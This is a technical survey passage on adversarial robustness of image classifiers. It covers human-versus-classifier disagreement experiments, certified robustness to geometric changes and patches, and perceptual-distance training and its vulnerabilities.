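All these experiments look for changes that affect networks and people alike. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for disagreements instead. They took four classifiers that other teams had adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. The classifiers' robust accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. They then generated controversial stimuli, images designed to make two classifiers give different labels with high confidence.

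For each image, they chose two classifiers, $f$ and $h$, and gave each its own target class, for example "lion" ($A$) for $f$ and "race car" ($B$) for $h$. They searched for an image $x$ that minimises

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log h(B\mid x),$$

where $f(A\mid x)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to $A$. If both classifiers give their targets 90%, the total is 0.21. If one gives only 1%, the total is 4.71, so the search has to satisfy both.

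Reznik and colleagues searched over the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that the results would contain object-like shapes. In earlier work on small images, altering pixels directly with two robust networks had often produced pictures that people could not recognize. The search used an evolutionary method, which tried batches of inputs and moved towards those that scored best, without using gradients. They kept the three best images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, which gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each labelled 168 images, choosing between the two target classes with no time limit, so ten people judged each image.

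| What predicts one participant's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built to make it disagree with another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images built with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench, on all images | 67.3% on average (60.7% to 73.2%) |
| One other participant | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants, on the images in the first row | 85.0% to 86.8% |

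### What the chance result can show

The four scores in the first row average about 50% because of the study's design, so they don't show that robust classifiers are no better than a coin toss. On every image in that row, the two classifiers give opposite answers, and a participant has to agree with exactly one of them. If nine of ten people choose "lion", the classifier that chose "lion" scores 90% on that image and the other scores 10%. Each classifier appears in the same number of pairs, so the four scores average about 50% whatever people answer.

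None of the four classifiers matched people much better than the others. A classifier that matched people closely would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants who followed one classifier's predictions with a realistic amount of inconsistency, and that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real participants, all four classifiers scored within three points of one another, so each was wrong about half the time on images that most people labelled alike.

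Ambiguous images do not explain this. The classifiers still scored between 45.3% and 54.5% when all ten people gave the same answer, and near 50% when participants said they were certain. With the classifiers' confidence taken into account, the ResNet-101 and the ConvNeXt-L corresponded weakly with people, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The search found confident errors on recognizable images for every pair of classifiers and every pair of classes tested. It does not measure how often robust classifiers disagree with people on ordinary photographs, because it discards every image on which the two classifiers being compared agree. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the four classifiers choose the correct label out of 1,000 between 71% and 80% of the time.

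The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison, because the researchers did not use them to build the images. They agreed with participants 14 points less often than participants agreed with one another, and they agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The 14 points probably overstate the gap on ordinary pictures, because the images were ones on which two strong robust classifiers had disagreed. The 17 share training data, and often a basic design, with those two, so they probably share some of their errors. The researchers did not select images to divide people in the same way. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people may have blind spots too, which are hard to find because researchers cannot run such a search on a person.

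Participants also had to choose one of two answers. Some of their agreement may come from cues such as colour, as in the experiments of Dujmović and colleagues. That would weaken the claim that people recognized the objects, but it would not explain why the classifiers failed to use the same cues.

### How the two bodies of evidence fit together

Robust classifiers can share many features with people and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Gaziv and colleagues altered a photograph by following a network's gradient, which tests whether the features that influence the network also influence people. People chose the target category only 60% of the time, although the network had presumably accepted it in nearly every case. Reznik and colleagues searched for places where the boundaries differ, a test that a classifier could fail even if it agreed with people on most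 pictures.

Adversarial training directly constrains a classifier only on images inside the norm balls around its training photographs, and the generated images did not have to lie inside those balls. Two classifiers can therefore meet the same robustness requirement and still label a strange-looking lion differently.

The kind of training may also explain some of the difference. All the classifiers in the 2026 experiment came from the L-infinity setting, while Gaziv and colleagues got their best results with L2-trained networks. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of robustness. They also tested no ordinary networks, so they cannot tell whether adversarial training had brought the classifiers closer to people. They cite a 2020 study by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which it apparently had, since people tended to agree with the robust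 network when it and an ordinary network disagreed about an image.

Making classifiers more norm-robust may not make them agree more with people. Among the 17 classifiers, agreement did not rise reliably with size, clean accuracy or accuracy under a PGD attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. Seventeen classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the test did not include AdvXL, which is far more robust than any of them.

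Training on a different objective might help more. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, not only how to tell the classes apart, so its training also affects how it classifies unusual images. In Golan and colleagues' study, such classifiers predicted people's labels better than purely discriminative networks did. Nobody has yet tested this on images like Reznik and colleagues'.

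## Can guarantees cover the changes people care about?

A photograph of a fire engine still shows a fire engine when tilted by ten degrees, but a certificate for a small Lp ball doesn't cover the tilt. Researchers have therefore tried to make classifiers robust to other sets of changes, from rotations and stickers to anything a person would fail to notice. The guarantees get weaker as the set gets closer to what people mean by "the same picture", and eventually there are no proofs at all.

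### Brightness, blur and rotation

An attacker who can only rotate an image chooses one number, the angle, while an attacker in an Lp ball chooses 150,528, one for each input value. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to adapt randomized smoothing to specific transformations such as rotation.

Brightness is the simplest case, because changing it adds the same number $b$ to every colour value. TSS draws one random $b$ for each copy of the picture, so the network votes on brighter and darker copies. Brightening by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ is the same as brightening once by $\alpha+\beta$, so an attack only moves the centre of the bell curve of random shifts. The label therefore holds for every shift smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\sigma$ is now the spread of the brightness shifts. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used $\sigma=0.4$, so a class with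 just over 84% of the votes keeps its lead for every shift up to 0.4, brighter or darker. A shift of 0.4 has an L2 length of 0.4 × 388, or about 155, while smoothing with pixel noise rarely certifies more than 3. The limit that shrinks L-infinity certificates as pictures grow does not apply, because the attacker can choose only one number.

Blurring also adds up if the square of the blur's radius measures its strength. Nobody can blur a picture by a negative amount, so the random blur can follow a one-sided exponential distribution, which certifies more than a bell curve of equal spread. With a mean of $m$, it covers every squared radius below

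$$m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)} .$$

With a mean of 10, certifying squared radii up to 36 takes about 98.6% of the votes.

Rotation doesn't add up in this way. Rotated pixels land between the positions of the old ones, so software has to blend neighbouring values, and two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one of 30. Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing many angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ in the range and running ordinary smoothing, with noise on the pixels, at each one. They then bound the longest L2 distance from any rotated picture to the nearest of the chosen ones:

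$$M=\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 ,$$

where $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the picture $x$ rotated by $\alpha$. If the smoothed classifier gives the right label at every chosen angle, each time with a certified radius larger than $M$, it gives that label at every angle in the range. For example, radii of at least 1 are enough if no rotated picture is more than 0.8 from a chosen one. To bound $M$, the software samples the angles much more finely and limits how far the picture can change between samples. This needs only image processing, so the network votes only at the coarser set of angles.

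The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for the most harmful setting. The undefended network has 74.4% clean accuracy.

| Change | Range | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified network under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
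| Blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | Up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, the certification gap is only 0.4 points, and clean accuracy is about two points below the undefended network's. Rotation and resizing require noise on all the pixels, which lowers clean accuracy by more than 20 points. The undefended network does about as well as the certified one under rotation and 13 points better when the attacker resizes the image. An operator who only needs accuracy against those two changes has little reason to use the certified network, though its proof rules out attacks that nobody has tried. Certifying one photograph took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

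The guarantees also hold only for the exact transformation analyzed. Li and colleagues' brightness change lets pixel values rise above 1, but an image file caps them at 1. A value of 0.8 brightened by 0.4 is saved as 1.0 instead of 1.2, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. The proof requires successive brightness changes to add up, so it does not cover a saved file in which many values have been capped. For rotation, the software blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so the corners never reach the classifier.

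An attacker can also combine changes, and each combination needs a separate proof. Adding brightness changes of up to 0.2 to the rotation lowers certified accuracy from 30.4% to 26.8%. Also allowing a pixel change of L2 length 0.05 lowers it to 26.6%. This allowance is tiny, since an error of one brightness step in every value has an L2 length of about 1.5. Camera noise alone would probably take a photo of a tilted print outside the certified set.

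The certified network does only slightly better than an undefended one on changes it was not trained for. Li and colleagues tested a network trained for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, which include fog and snow. It scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method without certificates.

### Geometric guarantees without random votes

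Rotations are hard for some kinds of proof to handle, even though only the angle varies. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls robustness to rotation intrinsically much harder to verify than Lp robustness, because pixel values change in a highly nonlinear way as the picture turns. The rotated versions of a photograph form a curve through the space of images. Bound propagation works with simple shapes such as boxes, and a box around the whole curve also contains a vast number of images that no rotation produces. The proof fails if the network misclassifies any of them.

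Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, reduced this waste with a system called DeepG. For each pixel, DeepG computes one straight line that stays below the pixel's value at every angle in the range and another that stays above it. It first fits the lower line to a sample of angles. The pixel's value may still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG calculates how fast the gap between the value and the line can change and lowers the line if necessary. Suppose the gap is 0.03 at the middle of a two-degree range and can change by at most 0.05 per degree. At the ends, one degree away, the pixel's value could be 0.02 below the line, so the line must drop by 0.02. Checking two one-degree ranges separately halves the distance to their ends, so if the gap is 0.03 at both midpoints, it can fall only to 0.005 and the line can stay where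 it is.

DeepG gives a deterministic guarantee, but it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it certified 62.5% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees and 10.6% for rotations up to 30 degrees. TSS certified 70.6% and 63.6% for the same ranges, and DeepG could not handle ImageNet.

Later work has made this approach much faster. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also certified a network for autonomous driving. In April 2026, engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published Super-DeepG, intended for systems that recognize runways during landing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, proved that the best line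 always touches at least one sampled value, so their program can try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope directly. This makes the method up to 526 times faster on a graphics processor. They report certificates on TinyImageNet's 64 by 64 pixel pictures for networks without special training, but none for full-size ImageNet photographs.

Because geometric transformations have so few settings, searching for the worst case is practical even when proving robustness is impractical. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, built a program that searches for the most damaging combination of transformations. It takes a few seconds per photograph for a ResNet-50. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, networks with more weights tended to be more robust to these combinations, and extra depth helped more than extra width.

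### Stickers and other patches

A square sticker of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image and contains 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them from black to white produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 55, far beyond any certified L2 radius on ImageNet. A certificate for patches has to cover any patch content in any position.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, does this by covering parts of the picture with masks, arranged so that at least one hides the patch completely wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. It returns a minority label if that label stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label.

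The certificate requires the classifier to label the unaltered photograph correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that means 666 masked copies of one photograph. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it, and the image under that mask is identical to the unaltered photograph under the same mask, so its label is correct. If every mask gives the same label, that label must therefore be correct. If a wrong label is in the minority, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong one. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch keeps it correct under every second mask, so PatchCleanser accepts it.

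PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a single square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% clean accuracy. Its masking works with any classifier, which is one reason for the high clean accuracy. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker uses a larger patch or adds a second one, and it assumes that the rest of the picture is unchanged.

### Training against a perceptual distance

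Rotations and patches are two items on a long list of possible changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover everything a person would fail to notice, using a distance computed by a neural network. They chose LPIPS, which runs two images through a network and compares the results at each layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all these internal values for an image $x$, after scaling to make the layers comparable, the distance is

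$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The set of permitted changes is then every image within a chosen distance of the original. Laidlaw and colleagues used adversarial training with this set in place of an Lp ball. The set has an irregular shape, so the attack cannot simply project an image back into it as PGD does. Instead, it subtracts a penalty from its objective when the distance exceeds the limit.

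Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against the judgments of people recruited online. Each participant saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of pairs that people called different correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. When the two pictures were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

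The correlation is between averages for groups of pairs, so it doesn't show that one distance limit is right for every photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the point at which people notice a change may depend on the image. In Sen and colleagues' small earlier study of when people first notice a change, distances of this kind did worse than a simple pixel norm.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They set the attack strengths so that people would notice each attack about equally often.

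| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | JPEG | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

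The "all five" column counts an image only if the network resists all five attacks. The perceptually trained network scored 32.5%, more than twice the best norm-trained network, although it was not trained against any of the five. However, the last column shows that it had almost no robustness to the strongest attack within a bound on the perceptual distance itself, which is the set of changes its training was meant to cover. Perceptual training also provides no certificate.

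### Distances that are themselves easy to fool

A distance computed by a neural network can have adversarial examples too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on 12,227 sets of small images, each containing an original and two distorted copies. In each set, everyone asked had agreed on which copy was closer to the original. The researchers altered that copy until the distance ranked it as the farther one.

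LPIPS is closer to human judgment than plain L2 distance on ordinary distortions but more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Without an attack, LPIPS matched human judgments on 92.4% of the sets, compared with 79.7% for L2. A PGD attack that moved each value by at most 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly less than the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct judgments and 24% of L2's. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of LPIPS's correct judgments.

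These attacks make the network assign a large distance to two similar images. An attacker can therefore find pictures that people would accept as the original but that are outside the permitted distance, where neither perceptual training nor a proof about images within that distance would apply.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training makes such distances much harder to fool. They fine-tuned CLIP's image network with L-infinity attacks of up to 4/255 and measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the network's outputs. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people on the NIGHTS test set about which of two pictures was closer to a third, which the attacker could alter.

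| Distance | No attack | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, three networks tuned on human judgments | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS, adversarially trained LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, also tuned on human judgments | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

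Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%. Croce and colleagues suggest that training suppressed the fragile features and left those more closely related to what a picture shows. The benefit depends heavily on the test. On BAPPS, a collection of small distorted image patches, the tuned robust CLIP agreed with people 74.7% of the time without an attack and 29.2% under the L-infinity attack.

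LipSim, a 1-Lipschitz network trained to imitate DreamSim, is the only distance in the table with a certificate. Its judgments differ from people's on 15% of the unattacked NIGHTS examples, and its certificate covers only an L2 ball. Robust CLIP is similarly limited, since Croce and colleagues trained it on an L-infinity ball and attacked it in Lp balls. The evidence that perceptual distances are reliable still comes from tests with pixel norms, which these distances were supposed to replace.

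A robust distance is already useful for finding images similar to known ones. Croce and colleagues used such a distance to detect pornographic pictures. An attack of size 8/255 reduced ordinary CLIP's detection rate from 91.6% to 4.2%, while robust CLIP's fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. Detection of this kind doesn't require a certified classifier, and none of these distances provides one for ImageNet.

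### Sets of changes learned from examples

Changes in lighting have no simple formula, but it is easy to photograph the same scene under different lamps. Wong and Kolter, in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), trained a generative model on pairs of this kind, each with an original picture and an altered version. The model $G$ takes the original picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and produces an altered picture. The permitted changes are all the pictures it can produce from a short enough $z$:

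$$S(x)=\{\,G(x,z):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The usual methods can then be applied to $z$ instead of the pixels. An attacker can adjust $z$ by following gradients, and randomized smoothing can add noise to it. Wong and Kolter trained and certified classifiers this way against changes in lighting and common corruptions such as blur and fog. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and photographs of scenes under varied lighting, not ImageNet.

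The certificate covers only the pictures the generative model can produce. If the model's training data had no pictures lit from below, it may be unable to generate any, and the proof then doesn't apply to them. A model can also generate pictures that no real lamp would produce, or that no longer show the object clearly. To be certified, the classifier then has to keep its label on pictures where that label may be wrong.

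Even a good generator does not reproduce a real photograph exactly. If its closest match is off by two brightness steps in every colour value, the error on a 224 by 224 picture has an L2 length of about 3. To extend the guarantee to the real photograph, the classifier would also need a certified L2 radius of 3 around the generated picture, and the best ImageNet result at that radius is 23.4%. Better generators reduce the error, but measuring it on test photographs does not prove a limit for new ones.

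### Letting people judge the result

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets attackers submit any picture that people can label without doubt. No formula limits the changes, and the picture need not be a modified version of an existing photograph. The only classes are birds and bicycles, and the classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure. The defender has to label ordinary pictures accurately and answer on enough of them, while making no confident mistakes on the attackers' pictures.

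This rule covers rotated, repainted and newly generated pictures, as well as stickers. It is broader than Laidlaw and colleagues' set, which includes only changes that people don't notice. However, people can judge only the pictures that attackers submit, so passing the challenge doesn't guarantee robustness to other pictures. Using birds and bicycles avoids the ambiguity of ImageNet's similar classes.

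### Why "looks the same" is hard to prove anything about

A proof has to hold for every image in a set, so someone has to define the set precisely enough for a computer to work with. Angles, masks and distances between features can all define a set this precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues call the lack of a precise mathematical account of human perception a key challenge for the field. People's judgments also depend on how long they look and what they are asked to decide, so a single definition might not suit every use.

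Defining the set by its label instead of its appearance makes the problem harder. To check whether an altered picture still shows a fire engine, a program has to recognize fire engines, which is the classifier's own task. Tramèr and colleagues showed formally that a perfect distance between images is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If the program is another neural network, the guarantee depends on that network being right about pictures an attacker has chosen.

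Named transformations avoid this only because a person chooses the range in advance. Adding 0.4 to every pixel value may make a dim photograph easier to recognize, but it can turn most of a snow scene white once the result is saved as an ordinary image file. The same ±0.4 range applies to both photographs, and choosing a suitable range for each would again require a judgment about what people can still see.
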